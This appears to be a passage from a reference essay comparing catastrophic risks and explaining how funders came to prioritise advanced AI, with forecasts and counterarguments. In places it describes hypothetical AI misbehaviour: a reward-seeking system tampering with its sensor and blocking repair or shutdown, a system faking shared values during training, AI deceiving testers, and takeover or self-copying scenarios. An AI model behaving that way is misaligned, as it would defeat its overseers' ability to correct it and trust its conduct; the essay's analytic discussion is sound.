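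Berger acknowledged a weakness in the argument. Anyone who examines their own species' history will find that it survived, however dangerous the past was, because an extinct species has no members left to look back. Bostrom had given a similar warning in 2002. The argument therefore needs support from direct evidence about particular hazards, and Berger had some.

For asteroids, he used a 2010 report by the US National Research Council. It put the yearly chance of an impact like the one that probably killed the dinosaurs at 1 in 100 million, and of an impact that might cause a global catastrophe at 1 in 700,000. NASA had already found all the asteroids of the dinosaur-killing size and 93% of those big enough that they might cause a global catastrophe, and none of them was on course to hit Earth in the next few centuries. The undiscovered 7% left a risk of about 1 in 100,000 for the coming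 century.

Volcanoes looked like a greater danger than asteroids. Eruptions large enough to cause major crop failures happen at most about once in 10,000 years, so the chance of one in the next century is below 1%. If the chance were close to 1%, a volcanic disaster would be a thousand times as likely as an asteroid disaster. But nobody can prevent an eruption, and scientists have limited ability to predict one, so Berger saw little that a donor could do.

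Among human-made dangers, he set aside nuclear war and climate change because American philanthropists were already spending tens of millions of dollars a year on nuclear security and hundreds of millions on the climate. He knew of no other catastrophic risk that received more than a few million.

That left three leading candidates, which he listed in the order he would have picked them: biosecurity, geoengineering (deliberately cooling the planet, for instance by reflecting sunlight) and AI. He thought each might have at least a 1% chance of causing extreme harm in the next 50 to 100 years, but stressed that such risks were very hard to quantify.

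Berger was not sure AI deserved even third place. Most academic AI researchers seemed to see no substantial risk in the rapid development of powerful autonomous systems, and he was inclined to defer to them. He kept AI on the list partly because he had seen no rigorous public assessment by credible AI researchers that justified the majority's lack of concern. He thought such an assessment might be worth funding even if it showed the majority was right.

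Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, added a dissenting note to the same post. He considered AI substantially more promising than Berger did, because the stakes could justify work that had only a small chance of making a difference. He wanted to know whether researchers were inactive because they had good reason to be confident or because they had not looked into the question, and he guessed the latter. The two men disagreed mainly about how much weight to give the experts' lack of concern.

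The next comparison was a spreadsheet that Open Philanthropy released with a progress update in early 2015. The update mentions a conference on AI held by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, and the $10 million that Elon Musk then committed to research on AI risks. The table shows some of the entries, with priorities from 1 (highest) to 5.

| Danger | Priority | Overall risk | Worst scenario, and its likelihood within 100 years | Plan |
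|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemics and biological weapons | 1 | High | Synthetic pandemic: quite plausible | Hire a specialist |
| Geoengineering | 2 | Medium-high | War or upheaval after one country uses it, or after severe climate change: plausible | Make grants |
| Geomagnetic storms | 2 | Medium-low | War or upheaval after continent-wide blackouts: plausible | Study the power grid |
| AI | 2 | High | Extremely powerful AI with the wrong values: plausible | Monitor |
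| Nuclear weapons | 3 | Medium-high | Nuclear winter: somewhat plausible | Monitor |
| Large volcanic eruptions | 4 | Low | Global collapse of agriculture: very unlikely | Monitor |
| Advanced nanotechnology | 4 | Medium | Self-replicating machines spread out of control: very unlikely | None |
| Asteroids | 5 | Low | Impact of an object over 10 km wide: extremely unlikely | None |

Open Philanthropy attached the words "highly uncertain" to every scenario it called plausible. It gave hardly any numbers, so readers cannot tell how much more likely "quite plausible" is than "somewhat plausible".

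Open Philanthropy did not set its priorities by risk alone. It gave geomagnetic storms, solar disturbances that can damage power grids, the same priority as AI despite rating their risk much lower. It saw a possible next step for storms in funding research on making the grid more robust, but it did not know what would be left to fund in AI after Musk's gift.

Biosecurity came first mainly because a full-time specialist could do a lot. Some preparations would help against natural pandemics now and engineered ones later. The US government was already spending about $5 billion a year on biosecurity while foundations spent very little, so a donor might influence far more money than it gave.

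### Why AI moved up by 2016

Karnofsky did not always favour focusing on AI. Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, from September 2016, describes how his view changed. He first heard about the danger from AI in 2007 from people who followed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small organisation associated with Eliezer Yudkowsky. He found the subject fascinating but noticed that almost nobody with relevant expertise endorsed MIRI's views, which he took as a sign that experts had strong counterarguments and weren't bothering to publish them.

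In 2012 he wrote a long critique of MIRI. His best guess at the missing counterargument was that advanced AI would be a tool that supplies information for people to use, not an agent that acts on its own goals.

Karnofsky began to doubt this after moving to San Francisco in 2013. Friends who worked in AI told him about colleagues who had no concrete reasons to dismiss the danger but showed no interest in it, or avoided the topic for fear of looking unserious. He expected AI researchers to ignore or mock Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Instead, the prominent computer scientist Stuart Russell agreed that giving machines the right values was a real problem, and Karnofsky found the published criticisms weak. None of the researchers whose views he saw used his argument about tools. Reports from the 2015 conference convinced him that the strong counterarguments he had imagined did not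 exist.

He concluded that no academic field had the relevant expertise. If researchers had never examined the question, their silence was poor evidence that the danger was imaginary. This removed an objection to working on AI, but it was not a reason to think the danger was large.

Karnofsky also drew the more doubtful lesson that he should in future count a lack of expert endorsement less heavily against an idea and give more weight to arguments that effective altruists took seriously. That may help a funder notice a neglected danger early, but it also weakens one of the few outside checks on a community that has become excited about the wrong thing.

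The next change concerned timing. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky (2016) put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at 10% or more. He gave little weight to surveys of experts because he thought most respondents had answered without much thought. He relied more on three young AI researchers, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt, who were listing the kinds of reasoning that people could do and machines could not.

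The list did not look especially long, and many of the problems on it seemed likely to have overlapping solutions. A single approach, deep learning, had already produced rapid progress in recognising images, transcribing speech and playing Go. Karnofsky would have given a much lower figure if the list had been long and each item had needed its own breakthrough. For comparison, he gave meat grown from stem cells no more than a 5% chance of competing with ordinary meat within the same 20 years. His estimate for AI now looks cautious, since many experts expect AI to transform society within a few years.

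The post ends by briefly comparing AI with other developments that might change the world as much. Karnofsky's candidates included a far greater ability to modify the human body and brain, extremely cheap clean energy, advanced nanotechnology, pandemics, worst-case climate change and dramatic shifts in politics or culture. He thought few of these were much more likely than transformative AI over the next 20 years, with pandemics the main exception. AI also stood out because progress was fast, nobody could name a clear obstacle, and a breakthrough might speed up most of the other developments.

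This part of the case is thinly supported. The argument about AI's timing takes up most of the post, while the alternatives get a list and a few paragraphs. Karnofsky called the search for alternatives informal and admitted that he had not investigated many of them to his satisfaction.

Karnofsky applied the three-part formula to AI in a companion post, *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. He had long thought the problem important and neglected. His main reservation had been that early work would be useless because future AI would rely on quite different methods. He gave this objection less weight once he thought transformative AI might arrive within 20 years. He had also learned of technical problems that researchers could start on immediately.

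One example is a system that learns by trying to maximise a reward. A system built this way to play video games earns its reward by scoring points. A more capable system that operates in the real world might get its reward more easily by tampering with the sensor that reports it, and then stop people from repairing the sensor or switching the system off. Tests might not reveal the problem, because the system would do this only once it was capable enough and knew enough about the world.

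Open Philanthropy had already rated the risk from AI as high in early 2015, so AI moved up its list more because Karnofsky had new views on timing and the value of early work than because he thought the danger was greater. He did not think a catastrophic accident was very likely overall, and he acknowledged that transformative AI might be more than 100 years away. He described the decision as a bet that would at first mostly require senior staff's time.

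Before committing himself, he tried to find critics. He asked 35 AI researchers to talk and spoke with 25, about three-quarters of whom were tenure-track academics or senior staff at private laboratories. He met fewer strong sceptics than he had expected. But a few well-known researchers who he thought might be highly sceptical had declined to talk, and most of the researchers he did speak with had spent little time on the question. The conversations are decent evidence that ordinary AI researchers did not find his plans absurd, but weak evidence that he was right.

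### Why nanotechnology dropped out

The funder Coefficient Giving published a separate investigation of nanotechnology, *Risks from Atomically Precise Manufacturing*, in June 2015. It covers a proposed technology that would build large objects by guiding molecules into exact positions. Eric Drexler, who developed the idea, envisages desktop factories that turn common elements such as carbon and nitrogen into anything modern industry can make, and more. Such factories could also make more factories, and the owner of one might be able to mass-produce drones or centrifuges for enriching uranium.

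The investigators could not establish whether the technology was possible. A review by the US National Academy of Sciences had found no specific flaw in Drexler's calculations but had not accepted them as a reliable guide to what future factories could do. Britain's Royal Society had found no evidence in the scientific literature that his tiny machines were possible.

More important for a donor, nobody was making a serious effort to build the factories. The US government had budgeted more than $1.5 billion for nanotechnology in 2015, but the money was for other kinds. The five specialists the funder interviewed thought progress was extremely unlikely to surprise anyone following the field closely, unless a government ran a secret project. Drexler and one other specialist thought dangerous forms of the technology might be possible within a decade if researchers agreed on a path and received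 substantial investment. The other three expected it to take longer.

The best-known nanotechnology disaster scenario, often called "grey goo", looked remote. In it, tiny machines consume the Earth's resources to copy themselves. Drexler said this could not happen by accident because someone would have to design the machines to do it. Specialists who discussed the scenario thought it was a distant prospect or that nanotechnology would bring other dangers first.

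Funders also had little useful work on nanotechnology to pay for. Drexler knew of no technical research programme for making it safe, whereas MIRI and the Future of Life Institute had each proposed one for AI. Policy research seemed premature while scientists disagreed about whether nanofactories could exist, and funding research to settle that question might bring the danger closer.

Researchers choosing by neglect alone would have favoured nanotechnology. The Foresight Institute, the largest organisation in the field whose accounts the investigators found, had an income of about $814,000 in 2013. But people can neglect a technology's risks because it is not yet dangerous. 80,000 Hours' *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing* similarly treats the problem as less urgent because few people are investing in the technology.

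The decision to focus on AI rather than nanotechnology has held up so far. According to *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Future of Atomically Precise Manufacturing* (2024), the field was still at an early stage, and older, speculative papers made up much of its literature.

The investigation was brief. Besides the five interviews, the investigators reviewed documents from Drexler and listened to three audiobooks. Nick Beckstead, who wrote up the investigation, disclosed that he had worked with Drexler at the Future of Humanity Institute. If that connection biased him, it probably made him more sympathetic to Drexler's ideas, so it does not explain why the funder dropped the subject.

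Nanotechnology had a story as dramatic as AI's, and specialists feared it just as much in 2008, yet the funder lost interest when it found no one building the technology. This counts against the view that these researchers simply prefer exciting stories. The episode also gives reason to doubt the specialists' estimates. On the same questionnaire, they gave nanotechnology weapons and AI each a 5% chance of causing extinction, and attention to nanotechnology later faded though no one had refuted the danger.

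The funder held AI to a slightly different standard. It dropped nanotechnology largely because the technology was not close, but Karnofsky wrote that he would have kept AI as a focus area, with a lower priority, even if the chance of transformative AI within 20 years had been negligible.

### How 80,000 Hours got from global health to AI

80,000 Hours reached AI through a search that began with global poverty. Todd traces the search to 2009, when Toby Ord showed him data on the cost-effectiveness of health treatments in poor countries. The best treatments did about 60 times as much good per dollar as the median one. If choosing carefully made that much difference within global health, switching to a different problem might make an even bigger difference.

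The founders considered factory farming next, because it causes vast suffering and attracts little money. Then researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute introduced them to the argument that future generations matter, which led them to focus on existential risks. Todd gives climate change, the obvious candidate, a lower priority partly because most of the Earth would remain habitable even in the worst scenarios of the UN's climate panel, with 6°C of warming. 80,000 Hours first wrote about catastrophic pandemics in 2014, and in 2016 it put AI at the top of its list.

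According to Effective Altruism Concepts' *80,000 Hours focus area recommendations*, by the 2016 scores, work on AI was over a thousand times more promising than work on health in developing countries. The ratio is uncertain because it depended partly on tractability, the least certain of the three scores. Readers could change the assumptions in an online quiz.

The list has since become more concerned with AI. In June 2025, 80,000 Hours' *Updates to our list of the world's most pressing problems* announced a new entry near the top, on small groups using AI to seize power. Nuclear weapons lost their separate entry and became part of the problem of conflict between great powers. Small Wars Journal (2026) reproduced the top of the ranking in January 2026:

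1. power-seeking AI systems
2. extreme power concentration
3. engineered pandemics
4. emerging challenges

The last group includes the moral status of digital minds and the possibility that competition forces people to gradually hand over control to AI. War between great powers, factory farming, the suffering of wild animals, global health and climate change rank lower. Nanotechnology and asteroids are not on the main list.

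In April 2025, 80,000 Hours decided to stop actively investigating problems unrelated to advanced AI, and it warns that its views on them will become dated. Its ranking of problems therefore combines fairly current thinking about AI with older conclusions about everything else. If an unrelated danger had grown in the past year, the ranking might not show it.

80,000 Hours says its ranking depends on its beliefs about transformative AI, existential risk and future generations, and on its willingness to back uncertain work. Without these, factory farming and global health would rank higher. But it thinks AI and pandemics could plausibly stay on top for someone who cares only about people alive today, if that person expects AI as capable as humans to arrive as soon as 2030.

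### How independent were the judgements?

Bostrom, Open Philanthropy and 80,000 Hours agree that AI is important, but many of the same people were involved, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement among three unconnected groups would be. Bostrom's institute employed or hosted Shulman, Beckstead and Drexler at various times. Daniel Dewey, whom Open Philanthropy hired in 2015 to survey the field of AI risk, had also worked there. The institute's researchers persuaded the founders of 80,000 Hours to take existential risk seriously, and 80,000 Hours now draws much of its research and advice from organisations such as Coefficient Giving.

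The network also influenced which dangers received attention. Open Philanthropy had followed AI for years, partly because GiveWell's audience was interested in MIRI, and GiveWell staff were talking to MIRI and one of its main donors by 2011. Berger wrote that his team had often looked into a danger because someone in its network suggested it. As far as he could tell, most people who compared catastrophic risks broadly had ties to effective altruism. Shulman had also warned Open Philanthropy of a bias in published estimates of existential risks, because people who believe the risks are large are more likely to publish estimates.

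Karnofsky listed a possible "echo chamber" among his reservations. The three researchers who advised him on timing were close friends he had met through GiveWell and effective altruism. He could not share much of what they and others had told him, and he did not expect his post to persuade outsiders. He also shared a house with Beckstead, though he thought his social circle had played only a minor part in changing his mind.

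One of his arguments was close to circular. In a shorter September post, *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, Karnofsky (2016) explained that he now had a higher opinion of effective altruists, partly because most of the causes they favoured had turned out to meet his organisation's criteria. But effective altruists had helped choose which causes the organisation examined and had supplied much of the evidence, so some agreement was to be expected.

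Even so, Open Philanthropy did not choose AI first and look for reasons afterwards. It initially ranked AI third, behind geoengineering. Berger published his doubts along with Karnofsky's reply, and Karnofsky had spent years arguing against MIRI. The greater fault is that outsiders cannot repeat the comparison. Open Philanthropy never published even rough estimates of how likely each danger was and how much a given amount of money would reduce it, so critics who disagree with the ranking cannot find the step where it went wrong.

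The 2022 tournament was closer to an outside check, and its superforecasters also ranked AI first. They gave AI a 0.38% chance of causing extinction, which is lower than the 1% Berger had in mind for his leading candidates, but his figure also covered disasters that humanity would survive.

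## What sets superhuman AI apart from other science-fiction scenarios?

In the film *The Terminator* (1984), a military computer called Skynet starts a nuclear war and builds robots to hunt the survivors. Some people dismiss the danger from superhuman AI because it reminds them of this film. Others probably find the danger easier to believe for the same reason.

### What a film can prove

In a 2007 essay, *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*, Eliezer Yudkowsky complained that people cite films about rebellious machines as though they were cases from history. Screenwriters choose events because they make a good story, so these films do not record anything machines have actually done. Someone who starts from a film's plot and corrects its sillier parts is still letting a screenwriter choose the starting point.

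A detailed story also tends to feel more likely than a vague one, although each added detail can only make it less likely. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked some professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off diplomatic relations in 1983. They asked others how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two powers would break off relations. The second group gave higher probabilities. But an invasion and a break in relations cannot be more likely together than a break in relations alone, because the break happens in every case where both do.

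The same reasoning applies to films about AI. *The Terminator* is one version of a broader scenario in which AI escapes human control and causes a worldwide disaster. The film adds that the AI belongs to the armed forces, uses nuclear weapons and builds human-shaped robots, and that survivors fight back. If each of these four details had a one-in-three chance of being right, given the ones before it, the film's plot would account for 1/81 of the broader scenario's probability. Showing that the plot was impossible would therefore rule out only about 1% of that probability.

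The remaining 99% may still be very unlikely. The wrong details in *Independence Day*, for example, are no reason to fear an alien invasion. H. G. Wells wrote about a time machine in 1895 and atomic bombs in 1914, and only the bombs were later built. Experts can misjudge such things too. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, recalls that Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry, told President Truman that the atomic bomb would never go off. Whether it would work depended on the physics, and its appearance in a novel was not evidence either way.

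### The argument without the film

The case for working on superhuman AI has five premises:

1. Companies are trying to build superhuman AI.
2. They are making measurable progress.
3. A more capable agent with other aims could displace humans.
4. People might be unable to reverse the mistake.
5. Work done now could make a difference.

These premises must all be true, so each one lowers the probability of the argument, just as each added detail makes a story less likely. Someone who gives each premise an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, should give the whole argument only 33%. At 50% each, the result is 3%. Both figures are high for a danger of this size, but a reader who finds every premise plausible may still overestimate how likely the conclusion is.

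Katja Grace of AI Impacts, the group that surveyed AI researchers, set out the reasoning about superhuman systems to look for weaknesses in it, and found many (*Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, 2022). She guessed that existential risk from AI is a reasonable concern, but she didn't see how anyone could think disaster overwhelmingly likely.

### How fast are the builders moving?

Companies openly say they are trying to build superhuman AI. OpenAI's 2018 charter describes its goal as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", and in 2025 Meta opened a division called Meta Superintelligence Labs. Ambition and money don't guarantee success, though. Kings paid alchemists for centuries to make gold, and the alchemists failed. The case for focusing on superhuman AI therefore also needs evidence that these companies are making progress.

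The best-known evidence comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. It gives models tasks, mostly in software, and estimates how long each would take a skilled person. A model's *time horizon* is the length of task, measured in that person's time, that it completes half the time. The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons double about every 3.6 months.

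Outsiders have checked the method. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used 228 tasks and 26 AI systems to test whether longer tasks are harder for AI. Difficulty barely rises with length between 2 and 30 minutes, so extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Growth since March 2025 has been above that flat range, which makes it more impressive than earlier growth. A blogger, ErnestScribbler (2026), found in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under every variation tried. But a systematic error in the human completion times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so the trend is more trustworthy than any single figure, such as 27 hours.

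AI has also advanced quickly in mathematics. In July 2024, Google DeepMind's systems solved four of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students, enough for a silver medal. A year later, experimental models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved five, enough for gold. AI systems have since moved beyond contest problems to ones that professional mathematicians had not solved.

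In mathematics and programming, unlike in many jobs, a computer can often check the answer. This lets developers train models on a huge number of problems using reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for success. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found faster progress on three measures, all weighted towards these two subjects, and warns that this speed-up may not extend to work that is harder to check. METR's new tests included some of that work. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

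Epoch AI, a research group, has also tested whether AI models can do its staff's work. In November 2026 it gave six models tasks from its ordinary work and graded the results by hand. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that no model did any task to the standard Epoch AI expects of employees. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch AI's index of benchmark scores. On research tasks, models reused existing ideas and had trouble picking out the main findings. A month earlier, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) had reported 65% for the two leading models of the time, so the top score is rising even on this less flattering test.

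*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) makes a harsher comparison, using AI companies' internal records of real research work. For tasks that AI completes with 80% reliability, extrapolations from METR's chart gave lengths 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as those in Google's. By Naam's figures, the length for OpenAI is about 12 minutes. Critics have answered that some of the companies' tasks may have been impossible for anyone, and that Anthropic, which has published less data, may be further ahead. Even a large correction would leave a wide gap between benchmark tasks and messy ones.

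### When might superhuman AI arrive?

Forecasts differ by decades. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the 2022 tournament, polled a panel in April and May 2026 about AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. This is a lower bar than superhuman AI, which must beat the best people. In the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such AI exists. If that happens, the median expert's central estimate for the date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. The median superforecaster's central estimate is 2047.

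Multiplying 80% by 25% implies that the median expert sees a roughly 20% chance of such AI by 2039. Holden Karnofsky made AI a priority at Open Philanthropy in 2016 based on a 10% chance of transformative AI within 20 years. The two milestones differ, but even a fairly slow forecast today exceeds that 10%.

The panel also has a record of underestimating AI progress. Its median expert predicted that by the end of 2026 the longest task a model could complete with 80% reliability would take a person 3.4 hours. METR measured 3 hours and 6 minutes on 8 May, before the survey had closed. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored several groups' forecasts against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated it most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. This is a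 reason to shift the panel's dates earlier, though accurate forecasts of benchmarks do not guarantee accurate forecasts of when superhuman AI will arrive.

The forecasters at the AI Futures Project, who wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, are at the other extreme. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect that in 2027 a company will probably have AI that, working without people, does research better than the world's best human researchers could without AI. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028, assuming nobody deliberately slows development.

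The biggest single reason for the 2027 forecast was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that progress at Anthropic was running at about twice its historical rate (plausibly 1.3 to 3 times), and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. But METR considered much of the evidence it had seen open to several interpretations. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the assessment.

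### Would a more capable system push people aside?

Nielsen summarises a common argument that humans have reason to be wary of anything more capable than they are, just as chimpanzees have reason to be wary of humans. The comparison holds only if the AI has aims that conflict with human ones and enough power to act on them.

The worry about aims is clearest for a system that always does whatever best serves one fixed goal. Almost any ambitious goal would give such a system reasons to acquire money, energy and computers, and to stop people from switching it off. Grace objects that no real system works this way, because always finding the best action takes an impossible amount of computation. She describes a range of thermostats, from one that turns the heating up and down, to one that also controls the windows, to one that builds a mining empire to keep a room at 68 degrees. Commercial AI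 could stay well short of that extreme. She points out that employers often prefer staff who follow rules to staff who pursue the company's success in unforeseen ways.

Aims can also be short-term. A person who cares only about winning a timed game of chess has no reason to spend the game making money to play better chess later. Since companies rarely plan a century ahead, Grace doubts they would have much reason to train AI with such distant goals.

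Part of her objection is weaker now than it was in 2022. Grace could then imagine that demand would mainly be for systems like GPT and the image generator DALL-E, which turn an input into an output without trying to achieve anything in the world. Developers now sell agents that carry out long projects, so customers evidently want a good deal of goal-directed behaviour, as those worried about superhuman AI predicted. But an agent that finishes a 27-hour programming job need not have any goals that outlast the job. Researchers have caught AI systems deceiving people in tests, but they disagree about whether this shows that the systems have lasting goals.

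Training might also produce aims close enough to human ones. Yudkowsky argued that human values are fragile. If a designer left out the dislike of boredom, for example, an AI might fill the future with endless repetitions of a single pleasant moment. Grace replies that people make this kind of mistake when they list values from memory, whereas modern systems learn from examples. Systems that learn to generate faces, for instance, include the nose without anyone having to list it.

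She allows for one large exception, which is that a system might work out that people were training it and pretend to share their values until it was free to pursue its own. Its good behaviour would prove little, and more examples would not help. Much of the disagreement about the third premise is about how likely training is to produce such a system.

Grace also doubts that intelligence confers as much power as the chimpanzee comparison suggests. She imagines Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, who may struggle all day to get a pot of water, and Bob, an average modern American, who can order drinks from across the oceans. Bob's advantage comes from knowledge that other people discovered and passed on. The Manhattan Project took a hundred thousand people several years, even with the brilliant mathematician John von Neumann among them. By this reasoning, a single machine somewhat cleverer than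 a person should not be able to invent more than a whole society can.

Within a society, too, intelligence is only one advantage among many. People with an IQ of 130 earn very roughly $6,000 to $18,500 more a year than people of average IQ. Money, allies and a reputation for honesty also bring power, and AI systems might start with none of them. If AI systems have no legal rights, their owners will keep whatever the systems earn.

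The obvious reply is that many copies of an AI engineer might run at once, rather than just one. A hundred thousand of them would match the workforce of the Manhattan Project, and they could share discoveries immediately. Grace accepts that AI would probably be better than people at absorbing written knowledge and at coordinating. She also thinks that AI systems with the combined ability of a million civilisations could probably take over. But she disputes the assumption that AI would add so much new thinking before people had learned to manage it.

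The fact that AI systems can be copied is a fairly good reply to the comparison with Alice, but it leaves open whether people would give these systems access to bank accounts, laboratories and weapons. There is commercial pressure to do so, because an agent that has to ask permission at every step saves its owner little work. But Grace notes that people who cannot tell whether a system is trustworthy have good reason not to use it for important jobs.

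Grace's most awkward objection is that the argument about AI, as it stands, would seem to show that corporations will destroy the world. They pursue goals, can do things that no individual can, and have aims that differ from those of humanity as a whole. One could answer that corporations consist of people, who can refuse orders or go to the police. Grace says that anyone making the argument about AI must then state this difference explicitly. They can, because a company staffed entirely by AI would lack that check, but their argument then depends on how far AI has replaced the people in an organisation, as well as on its intelligence.

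All of this would matter less if AI improved so fast that people had no time to react. Some researchers expect an *intelligence explosion*, in which AI builds better AI, which then builds even better AI. Grace replies that a feedback loop can run at any speed, and that technology has helped people improve technology for centuries without producing anything so sudden.

METR's assessment of Anthropic made Davidson (2026) much more confident that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderately more confident that an explosion will follow. His *Updates from METR report* describes a loop in which better AI does more research work, that work adds to the total research effort, and the effort produces better AI. He now thinks the link from better AI to more research work is much stronger than he had believed. He is less sure that extra work will keep producing extra progress, because researchers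 also need computing power for experiments. A twofold speed-up without a computing shortage rules out the most pessimistic views of that bottleneck, but the shortage could still appear later.

### Could people correct a mistake in time?

Societies usually let people try new technology and deal with problems as they appear. Nielsen gives the example of the ozone hole, which led to a treaty called the Montreal Protocol, and says institutions have largely overcome the early problems of thousands of innovations. Anyone who thinks AI is different has to explain why this method would fail for AI.

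The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI is not so different. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish between inventing a method, turning it into products, and getting organisations to adopt those products and change how they work. Each stage takes time. Factories needed about 40 years to get the full benefit of electric power, because owners had to rearrange whole buildings around it. In medicine and other fields where mistakes are serious, caution slows adoption further. Narayanan and Kapoor count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so by "normal" they do not mean unimportant.

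Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish capability from power. People decide what a system may do and can limit it with audits, fail-safes and narrow permissions. They expect supervising AI to become a growing part of human work. On this view, a dangerous fault would probably show up first in a small failure, while people could still fix it.

Evidence from real work fits their account fairly well. Epoch AI's models could not replace its staff, and Hong and colleagues observe that AI's economic impact seems to be growing more slowly than its benchmark scores. Newsroom America reports that Kapoor, responding to METR's November results, welcomed the more creative tests, was not surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks, and said much more work was needed.

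But slow adoption elsewhere does not slow AI laboratories. Anthropic can use a new model in its own research without waiting for hospitals to approve it or factories to change their layouts. If METR's estimate is roughly right, the companies that build AI are also its quickest adopters. They could then develop superhuman AI while most of the economy was still adopting earlier models. Nielsen similarly argues that dealing with problems as they arise works only if AI improves slowly enough for institutions to adapt.

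In late 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote a joint article with members of the AI Futures Project, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. Both sides agreed that AI able to do nearly everything people can do would not be a normal technology if it arrived and spread in the near future. They also agreed that aligning AI with human intentions remains an unsolved problem. They disagree mainly about whether AI that capable is coming soon.

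Irreversibility is a claim about what an AI system would do if people tried to correct it. People can recall a faulty car because the car does not resist. An AI system that had copied itself to other computers, or on which hospitals and power stations depended, would be much harder to withdraw. Nobody knows how much harder, because nobody has had to withdraw one. Irreversibility is therefore plausible, but there is far less evidence for it than for the rapid growth in capabilities.

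### Is there anything useful to do now?

Forecasts that superhuman AI will arrive soon weaken Karnofsky's old worry that early research would be wasted. If it arrives within a few years, it will probably resemble the systems that researchers can already study, so their findings are more likely to apply, but they will have less time to do the research.

Nielsen raises the more troubling objection that much research on making AI follow instructions also makes it more useful, and so brings dangerous capabilities closer. He also doubts that safeguards will last. The biologist Kevin Esvelt found that adapting an openly available model to help with pandemic agents cost only a few hundred dollars, so its safeguards would not stop anyone willing to spend that much to remove them.

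This objection applies to some kinds of work much more than others. Testing systems for dangerous abilities, as METR does, or securing a laboratory against theft does little to make AI more capable. Lifland and colleagues want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, which would slow capabilities directly. The fifth premise requires only that some work be useful, which seems likely. This does not show that the typical project is useful, or that a thousand more researchers would achieve much.

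### How the other scenarios compare

The table compares superhuman AI with other science-fiction dangers, using rough tests based on the five premises. The tests and ratings are this reference's own.

| Scenario | Known route to the technology | People paid to build it | Measurable progress | Stated path to catastrophe | Something useful to do now |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alien invasion | No | No | No | Yes | Very little |
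| Shutdown of a simulated world | No | No | No | Yes | Nothing known |
| Self-replicating nanomachines | Disputed | Hardly anyone | Little | Yes | Little |
| Engineered pandemics | Yes | Some, mostly for medicine | Yes | Yes | A lot |
| Superhuman AI | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes, but disputed | Yes, of uncertain value |

Every scenario has a stated path to catastrophe, since storytellers can easily invent one, so the useful differences are in the other columns. Aliens would bring their own technology, and if the world is a simulation, whoever runs it could switch it off without any human invention. Neither scenario involves a project on Earth that people could watch or regulate. Nanomachines come closer, but Open Philanthropy found no serious effort to build the factories they would require.

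Superhuman AI is rated only "partly" for having a known route because nobody has shown that larger versions of current systems, trained in similar ways, will become superhuman. The results in mathematics show that these methods can match highly talented people at some intellectual work. Epoch AI's results give reason to doubt that they already do so across all intellectual work.

The tests are biased, because someone who already knew the case for superhuman AI chose them and because they favour dangers that people build in public. They also measure how concrete a danger is now. The atomic bomb would have failed most of them in 1930, since physicists did not discover nuclear fission until 1938, yet the first bombs fell in 1945. Working on a danger that fails the tests is therefore a poor career choice today, but someone should recheck that danger from time to time.

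The case for taking engineered pandemics seriously is at least as strong as the case for superhuman AI. Nielsen cites scientists who accidentally made a mousepox virus that killed even vaccinated mice. He also describes mirror bacteria, hypothetical microbes built from mirror-image molecules, which immune systems might fail to recognise. Scientists who had been working towards making them publicly abandoned the work after studying the danger. Ways to prevent engineered pandemics, such as screening orders for synthetic genes and controlling the equipment that makes them, are also more familiar than those for superhuman AI.

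Coefficient Giving and 80,000 Hours therefore support work on both dangers. The two also overlap. Nielsen imagines a member of a doomsday cult who asks a superhuman AI to design a virus that spreads like measles and kills like Ebola. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with more than 10,000 recruits, tried to make biological and chemical weapons in the 1990s, with limited success. Even an AI system with no aims of its own could help such a group cause a catastrophe by supplying the missing expertise.

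## Why do some researchers study the whole AI transition and not only loss of control?

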